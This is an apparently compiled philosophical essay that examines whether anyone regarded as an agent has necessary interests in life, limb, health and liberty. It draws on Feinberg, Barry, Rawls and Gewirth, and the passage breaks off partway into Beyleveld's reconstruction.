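# Necessary interests of agents: why life, limb, health and liberty are imputed to anyone regarded as an agent

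## What agents and interests are

Suppose a stranger lies unconscious in the road. The people who stop to help assume it would be bad for her to die, lose a leg, fall ill or wake up locked in a cell, even though they know nothing about what she wants from life. They would assume the same of almost anyone.

In ethical terms, the helpers are ascribing interests to her, meaning stakes in things whose loss would leave her worse off. Philosophers disagree about what justifies this. It might be that most people want to stay alive and uninjured, so she probably does too, or it might be enough that she is alive or can suffer. Another argument starts from the fact that she is an agent, someone who forms intentions and tries to carry them out. On this view, any agent has a lasting interest in being able to act in future, and so in life, limb, health and liberty, whatever she says she wants. An interest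 that a person has simply by being an agent would be a *necessary interest*. Philosophers dispute whether there are any, and part of the dispute is about the meaning of words that people use loosely in everyday speech.

### Agents and intentions

An agent is a being that forms intentions and acts to carry them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a similar standard conception, owed mostly to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, in which an agent is a being with the capacity to act intentionally. The stranger is doing nothing at the moment, but she is still an agent because she has that capacity, as people do when they faint or fall asleep.

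Some philosophers use "agency" more widely and extend it to simple organisms that may have no beliefs or desires. Such organisms fall outside the definition unless they also form intentions. A further question is when it is right to regard something as an agent, since people do so very readily, even with animated objects on a screen. Daniel Dennett's test is whether ascribing beliefs and desires to a thing helps to predict what it does. Most defenders of the usual causal theory of action also require that the thing really has internal states with the right content. The two tests agree about a human stranger. But the argument from agency starts by supposing that somebody is an agent, and that supposition can be false. A viewer who takes a cartoon triangle for an agent may be committed to thinking that it has interests, but this does not give the triangle any interests.

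An *intention* is a commitment to bring something about, not just a wish that it happen. In 1963 Davidson tried to explain intentions entirely in terms of desires and beliefs, so that to act with an intention was to act on a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. He later saw that this left out intentions for the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book. The intention can't be a description of an action, because no action has begun, but it is more than a wish. Michael Bratman and others say the difference is commitment. A woman who wants to go to the coast may still be wondering whether to go, but once she intends to, she starts looking up trains and treats the question as settled unless something changes.

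Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing this commitment is. Most think it is a mental state. Michael Thompson, following Anscombe, thinks that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it, however little has happened so far. The difference matters little for interests, because on both views an intention extends beyond what the agent has already done. Davidson noticed that this is true even in the middle of an action. Almost everything people do takes time, and in the early stages their relation to the rest of the action is much like their relation to plans they have not begun. The stranger may have been partway across the road, intending to reach the other side, when a car hit her.

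A *general ability to act* is the power to carry out a wide range of intentions, including ones the agent has not yet formed. "General" here refers to how many different things a person could do if she came to intend them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) uses "general ability" differently, for a single skill that a person keeps even when she has no opportunity to use it. In its example, a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet still has the general ability to serve, but lacks the "specific ability" to serve there and then.

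The tennis player is still a useful example because the helpers fear more than one type of loss. An amputation or a long illness reduces what Kadri Vihvelin calls narrow abilities, which depend only on a person's internal makeup. Imprisonment leaves these intact. A tennis player in prison can serve as well as before but has nowhere to do it, so she has lost wide abilities, which also depend on her surroundings. Death removes both kinds. So if liberty belongs on the same list as life, limb and health, a general ability to act has to include room to act as well as strength and skill.

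### Being interested, wanting, and having an interest

We can know that the stranger is interested in beetles and wants it to rain without knowing what she has an interest in, in the sense of having something to lose. Brian Barry (1964), in *The Public Interest*, accused the political scientist J. D. B. Miller of confusing these things. Miller had said that an interest exists when some body of people shows a common concern about a matter, and had concluded that an interest of which its owners are unaware seems absurd. Barry traced this conclusion to an ambiguity in the word "concern". A person must know of a thing to be concerned *about* it, but can be concerned *by* it, meaning affected by it, without having heard of it, as happens with economic policies.

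Ordinary usage also supports Barry's view. People say that someone has mistaken her interests, or that she knows what they are but is not pursuing them. A man can admit that a measure would be in his interests and still oppose it, perhaps because he thinks it unfair. If interests were just concerns, these remarks would make no sense.

In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg says that a person has an interest in something when he has a stake in it, meaning that he stands to gain or lose depending on how it turns out. A stake in the literal sense is the money a bettor puts at risk. Feinberg admitted that the definition is strictly circular, since anyone who did not know what an interest was would probably not know what counted as gaining or losing either. He kept it because it brings out the connection between interests and risks. He wanted it for a theory of harm,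 in which to harm someone is to invade one of their interests, whether or not they know about it. If somebody libels a man among hundreds of people in a remote part of the country, and he never finds out, his interest in a good reputation has still suffered. So the stranger can have interests, and they can go badly, even though she is unconscious.

Feinberg divided interests into two sorts. *Ulterior interests* rest on stable, long-range goals that a person values at least partly for their own sake, such as producing a book, raising a family, building a dream house or advancing a cause. She has a stake in the book because she wants to write it, and she loses that interest if she stops wanting to. *Welfare interests* are interests in the indispensable means to such goals, whatever the goals may be. Health is his standard example, and he holds that a person has an interest in it even if she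 does not want it. He calls staying alive a "supreme welfare interest". Other people might achieve a few of her goals after her death, but most of what people aim at they must do or enjoy themselves, as when a would-be author wants to write a book and not just have it exist.

Wanting something, even strongly, does not by itself give a person a stake in it. Feinberg thinks that few football fans with no money on the match have an interest in their team's winning, however intensely they want it. If the team loses, they are disappointed, and Feinberg puts "loss" in inverted commas when disappointment is all they suffer. A passing desire to go to the cinema does not create an interest either. A want can ground an ulterior interest only if it is fairly deep-rooted and stable, the person can reasonably hope to fulfil it, and her own efforts can influence the result. A bet can give someone a stake,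 as with Feinberg's imagined gambler who has bet $50,000 that a sick man will recover. The sick man's health becomes one of the gambler's own interests, and he pays for the best doctors he can find.

The condition about one's own efforts looks too strict. A father whose daughter has emigrated and broken off contact can do nothing for her, but he still seems to have a stake in how her life goes. The main contrast, between not getting what one wanted and being worse off, holds without that condition.

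For Feinberg, a person can have a welfare interest in health without wanting to be healthy, because health serves other things she does want. He says that continued life has no value apart from the interests it serves, and he allows that someone in a hopeless and painful illness, who has "withdrawn his investments" from every goal, may have nothing to lose by dying. A welfare interest therefore requires that a person have some goal, though no particular one. The view that agency alone is sufficient for having welfare interests goes further than Feinberg does.

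### Opportunities and future wants

Barry himself proposed that a policy, law or institution is in someone's interest if it "increases his opportunities ...", a definition that does not use the idea of stakes. According to a note in *Interests in Political Theory* (1983), he applied the same test to actions in his book *Political Argument* (1965), so it covers calling an ambulance as well as passing a law.

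The definition is attractive because it explains how people can mistake their interests without anyone having to tell them what to want. Barry quotes a 1934 radio talk in which President Roosevelt asked Americans whether they were better off than the year before. Each listener could answer that for himself, but might still have had no worthwhile opinion about deficit financing. Someone who backs the wrong policy is mistaken about its effects, and an observer can point that out without questioning his ends. Barry noticed one usage that fits the definition less well. People tend to speak of a man's "best interests" when they expect him to use larger opportunities badly, as with a heavy drinker who wins the football pools.

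Barry connected his definition with the "civil interests" that John Locke listed in the *Letter Concerning Toleration*: life, liberty, health, "indolency of body" (roughly, freedom from pain), and outward possessions such as money, land and houses. Barry took the list to specify how a policy must affect a person to count as being in her interests. In the passage that the National Constitution Center reprints, Locke then confines the power of magistrates to these matters and denies them any authority over the salvation of souls. This limit fits the list, because people who disagree completely about salvation can all make use of health and liberty.

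A difficulty remains because wants change over time. A girl of sixteen may want to spend her life on the family farm and see no point in learning to read, but at thirty she may want to be a nurse. If only her present wants count, teaching her to read does not serve her interests. It may serve them greatly if her later wants also count, but nobody, including the girl, can say at the time what those will be. Partly for this reason, Barry modified his definition so that it is against a person's interest to lack the opportunity to satisfy "whatever wants" she may have in the future.

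The change shifts the emphasis from particular wants to things that would serve many different wants, and a sound leg fits that description better than a ticket for tonight's film. But almost anything, such as a knowledge of Morse code, might serve some want that someone will have one day, so the modified definition needs a way to distinguish important opportunities from trivial ones. Barry conceded in 1964 that the phrase about opportunities needed closer analysis. According to *Interests in Political Theory*, by the early 1980s he was distinguishing three versions of the concept: the satisfaction of preferences, happiness, and opportunities to act combined with access to material advantages.

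Feinberg and Barry disagreed about whether a desire for someone else's good counts among a person's own interests. Barry held that it does not, so when a man gives up his own opportunities to let others have more, his principles have overridden his interests. Feinberg answered that a parent's love can give her as real a stake in her child's happiness as in her own career. Suppose the stranger in the road cares only about her children. On Feinberg's view, her survival serves an ulterior interest of hers, since she wants to bring them up. Barry would have to leave those wants out and show that survival is in her interest because of what she wants, or may come to want, for herself.

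### Avowed wishes and imputed interests

An *avowed wish* is what a person sincerely says she wants. An *imputed interest* is an interest others ascribe to her without relying on what she says. The stranger avows nothing while she is unconscious, so every interest the helpers ascribe to her is imputed. Imputing an interest to someone can still take her wants into account. William Connolly (1972), in *On 'Interests' in Politics*, observed that every notion of interests seriously advanced in political writing refers somewhere to people's wants, preferences or purposes. He also thought that part of a theory of interests is explaining why some groups fail to recognise some of their own.

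Now suppose she wakes up and says, calmly and after some thought, that she does not care whether she keeps the leg. If the helpers imputed the interest to her as a presumption, they made a sensible guess, and should withdraw it now that they have better evidence. Hospitals and courts could work with presumptions of this kind alone. But "imputed" can also describe a fact about her that holds whatever she says. In that case, she has an interest in the leg even though she does not care about it, and she has told the helpers only that she does not want it.

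Mistakes of the sort Barry described do not settle the question either. She may say she does not care because she wrongly believes that she will walk sooner with an artificial leg than with a repaired one. She is then mistaken about means, and a surgeon can correct her on either understanding of what it is to impute an interest. The difference between the two understandings shows only when she has made no such mistake.

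Some presumptions also assume more than others. *Agent and Object*, a paper about people at the margins of agency, notes that when people's capacities to act are diminished, others can make reasonable assumptions about what they will value or have valued, or, more weakly, about what they will need in order to value anything. If the helpers assume that the stranger values running, she can overturn that assumption by saying she doesn't. The weaker assumption involves no guess about her goals, so learning them does much less to undermine it.

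Does being an agent by itself give the stranger an interest in her life, limbs, health and liberty? If so, does she still have that interest when she wakes and sincerely says she does not want it?

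## The argument from agency to interests in life, limb, health and liberty

When the car hit her, the stranger was acting on an intention to reach the other side of the road. The argument that she has necessary interests starts from the fact that she intended something, and it would be the same whatever she had intended. It has seven steps.

1. An agent forms intentions and acts to carry them out.
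2. Intentions look to the future, because carrying one out takes time.
3. Whoever intends an end is committed to being able to carry it out.
4. An agent will go on to form further intentions, and cannot now foresee what they will be.
5. An agent therefore has a stake in her general ability to act, and not only in the means to the ends she has now.
6. Other agents and events can reduce that ability.
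7. Anyone regarded as an agent therefore has a standing interest against the losses that reduce it. For human beings these include death, maiming, illness and confinement.

This is a reconstruction and not any one philosopher's wording, though several writers have defended parts of it.

Few people would dispute the argument's opening steps. According to Swinburne's memoir *John Lucas* (2022), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that nobody could make a difference to the world without thinking of it as being one way at first and then another way because of what they did. Lucas also held that agents have to distinguish what has happened from what is likely to happen in order to know how to act. A past danger is a reason to rejoice, while a future one is a reason to fear.

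Step 3 concerns one end at a time. If the stranger means to swim on Saturday, she needs whatever swimming takes, which is a fairly short list. Step 4 is supposed to lengthen it. Ian Gough, who writes on human needs and social policy, gives the "non-specificity of future preferences" as one reason not to measure people's wellbeing by how far they get what they prefer. Barry faced the same difficulty with the farm girl's later wants. Even a single plan leaves some later choices open. A woman who intends to go to the coast has not yet decided which train to catch, or what to do if it doesn't run, and will have to decide on the way. So any project of some size requires abilities that its owner could not list in advance.

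The move from step 4 to step 5 is still the weakest point in the argument. Even if the stranger will need to be able to carry out each intention when she forms it, it does not follow that she has a stake in all those abilities now. A man who always supports the local football team, and who will move to Leeds in ten years, will one day care how Leeds United do, but he has no stake in their results now. To close the gap, a defender has to add that what will matter to a person later already counts towards her interests. Philosophers who tie interests to present wants deny this.

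Step 6 is that agents are *vulnerable*, meaning that other agents or events can thwart their intentions or reduce their ability to act. One reason is that they live in a *shared world*, where one agent's actions can change what another can do. The driver wanted to get home and the stranger wanted to cross, and they were using the same road. Vulnerability is not part of the definition of an agent, and an agent without a body might lack it or have it in some other form.

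Lucas had many of the materials for this argument, but those described here are premises about human nature and society. None of them derives an interest in life or limb from agency alone, and they are no reason to credit him with the seven steps. In a lecture on evolution and freedom in *The Genesis of Mind*, he said that to call people free is partly to say that they can do a reasonably wide range of things without harmful consequences. By Swinburne's account, *The Principles of Politics* (1966) works out which laws and institutions would suit people who have to deal with one another and who are only partly unselfish, rational and well informed. *On Justice* (1980) is largely about what makes procedures for reaching decisions just. In *Justice*, Lucas (1972) set out to explain why justice is, along with liberty, "a peculiarly fundamental ideal".

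### What "committed" means

Everything after step 3 depends on what "committed" means. It could describe how people usually feel, what they would be irrational not to care about, or what it is to intend anything.

On a psychological reading, step 3 is the generalisation that people who intend things nearly always want to keep the power to do them and to go on being able to act. Supporting this would take evidence about what people want. Becker (2000), in *The Good of Agency*, an essay on disability rights, comes close to asserting it. He compares four conditions: being an active and effective agent, having projects but being wholly unable to act on them, being conscious without the capacity to form projects, and being in a persistent vegetative state. He believes that people strongly prefer the first, for themselves and for those they care about. He says that his only evidence is "in the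 conversational atmosphere", in what passes for common sense when people discuss such things, and that he knows of no systematic evidence either way.

Becker considers some apparent exceptions. People long for dreamless sleep and want to be unconscious during surgery, but they expect to return to active life afterwards. Some admirers of Eastern religious practices say they value agency only as a means to tranquillity. Becker replies that they still expect to reach tranquillity by their own efforts and would not accept a neurological injury that produced it. He is less convincing when he says it is hard to believe that anyone facing permanent paralysis, with the mind intact, would not prefer death, because healthy people are poor at imagining what it is like to live with that condition.

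A further difficulty with using Becker's generalisation here is that the preference he describes is for being an agent at all. He says that people do not think themselves less than agents just because their options are limited, and a woman with one hand is as much an agent as a woman with two. So even if nearly everyone has the preference, it supports an interest in life much better than an interest in a hand. It would also support only a presumption about the stranger, which would fail if she turned out to be an exception.

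On the rationality reading, it is irrational to intend an end and be indifferent to the necessary means. People who ignore this requirement don't refute it, just as people who add up wrongly don't refute arithmetic, which is an advantage of the reading. Suppose the stranger intends to swim on Saturday, knows that she needs her leg for it, and does not care whether the surgeon saves the leg. She is being irrational, but she can satisfy the requirement equally well by caring about the leg or by giving up the swim. She can give up any particular end, but she can't give up all of them and remain an agent, so she will always need some abilities. Whether she must always need a wide range of them is less clear, because a cautious person might limit her ends to those she can pursue with the abilities she has left.

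The requirement also concerns what she should care about, which can include things whose loss would not leave her worse off. Suppose a man intends to gamble away his savings tonight and needs a bus to reach the casino. Given his end, it would be irrational for him not to care whether the bus comes, but he is better off if it breaks down. The example counts against the view that people have a stake in the means to every end they adopt. It is a much weaker objection to step 5, since a man who could never again get himself anywhere would have lost something, whatever he was planning that evening.

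On the conceptual reading, step 3 follows from what an intention is. A person can wish to jump over the moon but can't intend to, because she knows she can't do it. But the link between intention and ability has to be fairly loose. Davidson imagined someone pressing hard on a page to make ten carbon copies and doubting whether all ten would be legible. If they are, he has made them intentionally, although he had no confidence that he could. Perhaps intending an end requires only that the agent not regard it as impossible. Even this requirement distinguishes intending from wishing, and it shows that anyone who intends something is relying on abilities she may or may not have.

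The argument can move from reliance to interests only if it is also part of the concept of an agent that losing those abilities leaves an agent worse off. Burri (2014) defends something like this in *A Rights-Based Perspective on Permissible Harm*. On her view, people, in so far as they are agents, value setting their own goals and pursuing them effectively for their own sake. Whatever promotes this is good for them, and whatever detracts from it is bad. Burri says the failure of a project is bad for us as agents in exactly the same way that a punch on the nose is bad for us as beings who can feel pain.

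One could object that being worse off "as an agent" need not mean being worse off overall, just as someone who can no longer get cigarettes is worse off as a smoker but may be better off overall. Burri would answer that being an agent is not optional in the way an occupation or a habit is. Following Robert Nozick, she holds that rational beings can form long-term plans and govern themselves by reasons, and that living this way fits their nature. If that is right, the stranger has an interest in her abilities whether or not she is typical or thinking clearly. But this is a substantial claim about what is good for rational beings, and a dictionary definition of "agent" would not establish it.

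A defender of the argument from agency can support different steps in different ways. Dowling (1990), in *Universalizability, Needs, and Moral Judgements*, argues that all persons share certain "non-volitional" needs for the capacities, abilities and drives without which they could not function or flourish. He thinks that both empirical evidence and a priori argument support this. If agents have a stake in their general ability to act, this is probably a truth about agency, but people have learned from experience that a human being's general ability to act depends on having blood and hands and not being locked up.

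### How each of the four interests follows

Death ends all of a person's abilities at once, so the argument that she has an interest in life hardly depends on which projects she has. Burri gives two reasons that agents have, as agents, to postpone death. One is that death would thwart plans already under way. Burri imagines explaining why she would not risk a bungee jump, and lists things she still wants to do, such as running a marathon and reading Borges in Spanish. Bernard Williams called such wants "categorical desires" because they give a person a reason to stay alive to fulfil them, whereas the desire not to go hungry matters only if she is going to be alive.

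Her other reason, which is closer to step 5, is that agents value having time ahead of them before they know what they will do with it, as a painter values having canvas. If a trustworthy psychic told someone she would die within two years, several of her current projects would become pointless and she would never take up some others. Burri adds that it is reasonable to prefer twenty more years to ten even if the two lives would be equally good overall, since the longer one leaves time to start a family or retrain as a vet.

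An interest of this kind can be outweighed. Burri allows that death may be the better outcome for someone whose remaining life would be terrible, but says it is still bad for her in one respect if it thwarts her plans. She also describes an old person who has no plans or projects left but enjoys her morning tea, the view from the window and the cat on her lap. Burri thinks death is not bad for this person as an agent, although it may still deprive her of a pleasant life. The seven steps lead to a different conclusion. The old woman still intends to put the kettle on, and will probably intend to do so tomorrow, so by the definition in step 1 she is an agent and has an agent's interest in staying alive, though it may be a small one.

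Maiming removes some powers and leaves others, so the interest in limbs is less uniform than the interest in life, and the argument supports it only where function is lost. If a surgeon could replace the stranger's hand with an artificial one that worked just as well, the only loss the argument would count is her time in hospital. Ordinary judgements about injury count more than lost function. According to *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury*, a paper on when setbacks violate rights, a punch that breaks the victim's nose harms her more than one that splits her lip, because it does more damage to her bodily integrity. Yet a crooked nose may not prevent her from doing anything. If she has an interest in an intact face, it must come from something other than her agency.

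Illness often leaves a person's powers in place but makes them unreliable. Someone who has seizures, or who cannot get out of bed on one day in three, may be as skilled as ever, but she can't settle in advance what she will do, and much of the purpose of intentions is to settle that. Swinburne reports that Lucas thought agents could make no difference to the world unless the same causes had the same effects. When a body responds to its owner's efforts only some of the time, that regularity breaks down locally.

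Some philosophers define health as a kind of ability. Lennart Nordenfelt defines it as the ability to achieve one's vital goals. Venkatapuram's *Health, Vital Goals, and Central Human Capabilities* (2012) changes this to the ability to achieve or exercise a cluster of basic human activities. On such definitions, any loss of health is a loss of ability. If health is instead normal biological functioning, some illnesses may never affect what a person does. A man might have a slow tumour of this kind and die of something else, and the argument from agency gives him no interest in being without the tumour. Burri holds that health sets the range of projects a person can realistically pursue, and compares it to a painter's colours. A painter with no good colours left has no use for more canvas, and likewise the value of more time to an agent depends partly on health.

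A confined person, like the tennis player in prison, keeps her powers but can't use them. Locking a door is the plainest way to confine someone, but a threat can have much the same effect. A woman whose husband will beat her if she leaves the house is physically able to leave, but on Lucas's account of freedom she is unfree, because she can't leave without suffering for it. He gives the example of arsenic, which he is not effectively free to eat because it would soon kill him. The example also shows that some restrictions on freedom matter very little to an agent. The argument depends on how many of the things she might come to intend are closed to her, and she will rarely intend to eat arsenic.

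### Ten projects

Suppose the stranger will have exactly one project tomorrow, and it is equally likely to be any of ten things. She could carry out eight of them if she were well, five if she lost a hand, and two if she were in a cell with paper and a few books.

| Possible project | Unhurt | Without a hand | Confined | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a letter; learn a poem by heart | yes | yes | yes | no |
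| Visit her sister; teach a class; walk to the sea | yes | yes | no | no |
| Throw a pot; play the cello; row across the lake | yes | no | no | no |
| Swim the Channel; sing a lead at the opera house | no | no | no | no |
| **Number she could carry out** | **8** | **5** | **2** | **0** |

Each project has a one in ten chance of being the one she wants to carry out tomorrow, so her chance of being able to do what she wants is 80% if she is unhurt, 50% if she loses a hand, 20% if she is in the cell and zero if she dies. If illness keeps her from using her powers on half of all days, her chance falls from 80% to 40%, although she still has all those powers and knows how to carry out every project in the first column.

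In general, let *A* be the set of projects she could carry out and let $p_i$ be the probability that project *i* will be hers. Her general ability on this measure is

$$G(A) = \sum_{i \in A} p_i .$$

Let *B* be a set that contains every project in *A* and some others. *G(B)* is *G(A)* plus the probabilities of the extra projects, and probabilities are never negative, so *G(B)* can't be lower than *G(A)*. The same holds if each $p_i$ is multiplied by a positive weight to reflect how much the project matters. So a defender of the argument can say that the stranger has an interest in her hand without knowing what she wants to do with it.

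But the larger set need not score higher. If an agent has one fixed project, learning the poem, then that project has probability 1 and every other has probability 0. She scores 1 whether she is unhurt, has lost a hand or is in the cell. Only death would lower her score. Step 4 is therefore false for her, and on this measure she has no interest in keeping her hand.

A defender can reply that there are probably no such people. Someone who does nothing but study poetry still has to dress, cook and open doors, and she can't be certain that she will never take up pottery. But if there is one chance in a thousand that she will want to make a pot, and she has no other use for a second hand, losing it reduces her score by 0.001. So the argument can show that nearly everyone has some interest in keeping both hands without showing that the interest is large enough to matter.

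The table also depends on an unstated assumption that the stranger's likely projects stay the same whatever happens to her. But people adapt. Suppose that after losing a hand she comes to want only things that she can do with the other one. If the probabilities are revised to fit her new projects, her chance of being able to do what she wants rises from 80% to 100%, and the loss counts as a gain. This is a simple case of adaptive preferences, which Gough lists among the defects of measuring wellbeing by preferences. To avoid this result, a defender of the argument has to hold the probabilities fixed and count projects that she no longer wants. The measure then records the range of things she can do rather than how often she succeeds. Someone who thinks that only success matters will see no reason to hold the probabilities fixed.

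Extra options can also harm people in ways that the measure leaves out. Robbers have reason to threaten a bank clerk only if she can open the safe, so a person can sometimes be better off overall with less ability. This doesn't show that the ability is worthless to her, since she would presumably like to be able to open the safe after the robbers have gone.

### Whether the list is complete

If the four interests come from their contribution to general ability, anything else that contributes as much should be included. Property is an obvious candidate. Stoljar (1984), in *Life, Limb and Property*, counts it with life and limb among the most necessary conditions for pursuing one's life compatibly with the similar interests of others. For Stoljar, the rights to life and limb protect a person's physical and mental integrity from interference, and the right to property extends this protection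 to things, assets and sometimes opportunities. The stranger can't throw a pot without clay and a wheel. But she doesn't have to own the wheel, since a potter in a shared workshop may be able to do just as much. So the argument supports an interest in having the use of things, and ownership is one way of securing it.

Knowledge has at least as strong a claim as a hand to be on the list of necessary interests. If somebody gives the stranger a false map, she will not reach her sister's house, even though she is uninjured and free to move. Ignorance can also keep an agent from thinking of a project at all, as with the farm girl who never learned to read. The traditional list may omit knowledge because it was drawn up with assaults and prisons in mind. Reputation is a more doubtful case. A teacher whom everyone wrongly believes to be a thief will find it hard to get a class to teach, so she has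 lost some ability. But Feinberg's libelled man loses no ability, because his good name suffers only among distant people he never meets, so any interest he has in his reputation there does not come from his being an agent.

Human beings also depend on company to become agents. *Societal Preconditions for the Satisfaction of Basic Needs*, a chapter in a book by Len Doyal and Ian Gough, claims that people can acquire the ability to act only through the positive actions of others, who acquired it the same way. An infant whom nobody spoke to would never deliberate in words about what to do. But this concerns how agency begins, and an adult hermit may keep his abilities for decades without seeing anyone. An interest in being loved is even harder to derive from agency. *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury* counts being loved among a person's most vital interests, and most people would agree, but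 hardly anyone wants love because it would let them carry out more projects.

Pain is missing for the same reason. A migraine that stops the stranger from teaching her class reduces her ability, and so comes under health. A minute of agony at the dentist's that has no lasting effect and doesn't interfere with her plans changes none of the figures in the table. Locke did include freedom from pain among his civil interests, and the minute is clearly bad for her, but it is bad because she can feel. The seven steps establish the same interests for an agent that cannot feel pain, and they establish none for a creature that suffers without ever forming an intention.

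### Basic needs and primary goods

Doyal and Gough's *A theory of human need* (1991) is the best-known attempt to put an argument of this kind to practical use. It holds that health and autonomy are universal and objective needs, against writers who thought that needs were relative to a culture or to a person's own opinions. The New Economics Foundation's *Basic human needs* (2014), which introduced a later working paper by Gough, explains that people must meet these needs to pursue their own goals, take part in society and reflect critically on the conditions in which they find themselves. It divides autonomy into *autonomy of agency*, the ability to take action and participate, and *critical autonomy*. Health and autonomy of agency together roughly correspond to life, limb, health and liberty. Critical autonomy is missing from that traditional list and is close to the interest in knowledge.

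This account of human needs, however, relies on premises about human beings that the argument from agency does not use. Gough describes needs as preconditions for avoiding serious harm, which Doyal and Gough understand largely as being unable to take part in one's form of life. By that definition, a contented recluse who kept all her powers of action might still count as seriously harmed if something other than her own choice had cut her off from everyone else.

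Gough also holds that needs are satiable and non-substitutable. A person can have enough of what she needs, and plenty of one thing does not make up for a lack of another. The ten-project measure has neither feature. It goes up with every extra project, so by that measure a woman who lost a hand and gained three new skills would be no worse off than before. Becker's view of disability is closer to Gough's. He thinks that society should help everyone reach a conventional level of agency, but that a limitation which leaves someone with fewer options than other people does not by itself call for help. The seven steps do not settle whether agents have an interest in every increase in ability or only in having enough. If enough is all that matters, the argument yields an interest in life and in not spending years in a cell, but it may not yield an interest in the tenth finger. An interest in every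 increase would cover the finger, but also a pilot's licence.

Soper raises a related problem in *A Theory of Human Need*, her review of the book of the same title. A theory of universal needs that confines itself to very general goals will offend relativists less, but it can also contribute less to policy. Relativists, she says, object chiefly to attempts to specify exactly what the needs are. "General ability to act" is about as general as a goal could be, so almost anyone could accept it, but people who did could still disagree about whether a town should spend its money on a clinic or a library.

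John Rawls's account of primary goods is also related to this argument. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he defined primary goods as things that every rational person is presumed to want, because they are normally useful whatever the person's plan of life. The social primary goods include rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the natural ones include health and vigour. Rawls needed such a list because he asked which principles of justice people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents or aims. The agent at step 4 is in a similar position, although she doesn't know her aims because she hasn't formed them yet, not because of a stipulation like Rawls's.

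Lucas, in *On Justice*, thought that people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance could not make a definite choice. According to Swinburne, he argued that the best society for me depends on what sort of person I turn out to be. Someone behind the veil cannot even rule out being a compulsive murderer, who would do best in a society that punished nobody. This objection may have some force against Rawls's principles, but it does little to weaken the idea that some goods serve nearly any aim. The murderer wants no punishments because he wants to stay alive and out of prison, as nearly everyone does.

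Rawls allowed that some people, for religious or other reasons, might not want more of the primary goods. He thought people behind the veil should still rationally assume that they want more, since nobody would force them to accept a larger share and nobody suffers from having a greater liberty. The same reasoning supports the larger set in the ten-project example, with the same exceptions. In his later work, including *Political Liberalism* (1993), he described primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens, rather than what they are presumed to want. That change protects the list from psychological counterexamples, but it also ties the list to a political role, while the people kneeling beside the stranger do not ask whether she is a citizen. Rawls did not try to derive the primary goods from agency alone, whereas Alan Gewirth tried to do so for freedom and well-being.

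## Gewirth on the goods every agent must value

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth began with someone who already wants something and is acting to get it, whereas Rawls's people behind the veil do not know what they want. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Gewirth tried to show that anyone who acts for a purpose contradicts herself unless she accepts a moral principle about the rights of all agents. The opening steps of his argument concern only what an agent must value. Most of his critics have attacked the later steps, which lead from what she values to what she has a right to.

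Pomona College's *Gewirth’s Argument* (2019), a course handout, sets them out as statements that an agent makes or has to accept. In substance there are three:

1. I am doing X in order to achieve E.
2. E is a good thing.
3. Freedom and well-being are "necessary goods" for me, things I cannot do without.

The stranger could have made the first statement as she stepped off the kerb, with "walk" for X and "reaching the other side" for E. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, "good" in the second statement means only "worth achieving" by whatever standards the agent has. A burglar thinks it worth breaking into a house, and a man who knows that he is ruining his health by overeating still thinks it worth having another helping. Gewirth infers this from the fact that they act without being forced to.

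The third statement depends on two features Gewirth finds in every action. Action is voluntary, because the agent controls what she does by her own unforced choice, and purposive, because she is trying to bring something about. Freedom corresponds to the first feature and well-being to the second. A mountaineer and a tomato grower need different equipment, but neither will achieve much without control over their own behaviour and some general capacity to get things done. Since both act in order to succeed, Gewirth thinks both must regard these conditions as good.

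### Freedom and the three levels of well-being

Gewirth understands freedom as an agent's actual ability to control her behaviour by informed and unforced choice. Violence, coercion and deception can take it away, as can addiction or compulsive obsession. Regan (1999) points out in *Gewirth on Necessary Goods* that this freedom has an internal, psychological side and an external, legal and social side, and that Gewirth often blurs the two. The liberty on the traditional list, which a prisoner lacks, belongs to the external side.

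Well-being has three levels. *Basic* goods are the preconditions of acting, such as life, health, physical integrity and a reasonably stable mind, and the food and shelter that maintain them. *Nonsubtractive* goods keep an agent's capacities from shrinking. She has them as long as nobody robs her, slanders her or breaks promises to her. *Additive* goods, such as education, income and self-esteem, increase what she can do.

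Capps and Pattinson, in *The Past, Present and Future of Ethical Rationalism*, explain that Gewirth ranks the levels by how much an agent needs each good in order to act, with basic goods first and additive goods last. The ranking helps answer a question the seven steps left open, how to care about a finger more than a pilot's licence. The licence is an additive good, so it ranks below anything whose loss would reduce the abilities a person already has.

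Life and health fit easily among Gewirth's basic goods, but limbs are harder to place. He lists physical integrity as basic, yet the stranger can still act after losing a hand, so by Gewirth's own definitions a hand looks more like a nonsubtractive good. He also includes knowledge and reputation, which the traditional list omits.

### What the agent must accept

Gewirth reports what the burglar has to accept, without himself asserting that the burglar's purpose, or even the burglar's freedom, is good. He calls this the *dialectically necessary method*. An argument is dialectical, in his sense, if it starts from what some speaker claims and works out what follows. It is dialectically contingent if the speaker merely happens to hold the starting claim, as when someone argues with a vegetarian from the vegetarian's own view of animal suffering. It is dialectically necessary if every agent has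 to make the starting claim because it comes from the structure of action. "I do X for purpose E" is supposed to be such a claim.

The method lets Gewirth avoid proving that anything is good. But the people kneeling beside the stranger want to know whether losing her leg would leave her worse off, and his argument shows only that she is committed to regarding the loss as bad. They need a further premise, perhaps that whatever a person must value to avoid contradicting herself is good for her. That premise is plausible, but it is the kind of claim about what is good for people that Gewirth's method was designed to avoid.

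The stranger can be committed to all of this without ever having thought about it. Anyone who believes that all metals conduct electricity and that copper is a metal is committed to thinking that copper conducts, even if she has never considered the matter. Adrian Piper objects in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that a free agent can satisfy the conditions of free action without ever having thought about them. Piper adds that somebody who puts herself through law school commits herself to nothing about the nature of agency unless she thinks of what she is doing in those terms, or would if asked, or another person correctly interprets it that way. But Gewirth needs only the claim that an agent could not consistently deny the third statement if she considered it.

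### Beyleveld's reconstruction

The legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld defended Gewirth at book length in *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991), dividing the argument into three stages. Beyleveld, in *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?*, describes the reconstruction as mainly a clarification, and says that Gewirth fully endorsed it. In Capps and Pattinson's outline, the first stage runs roughly as follows:

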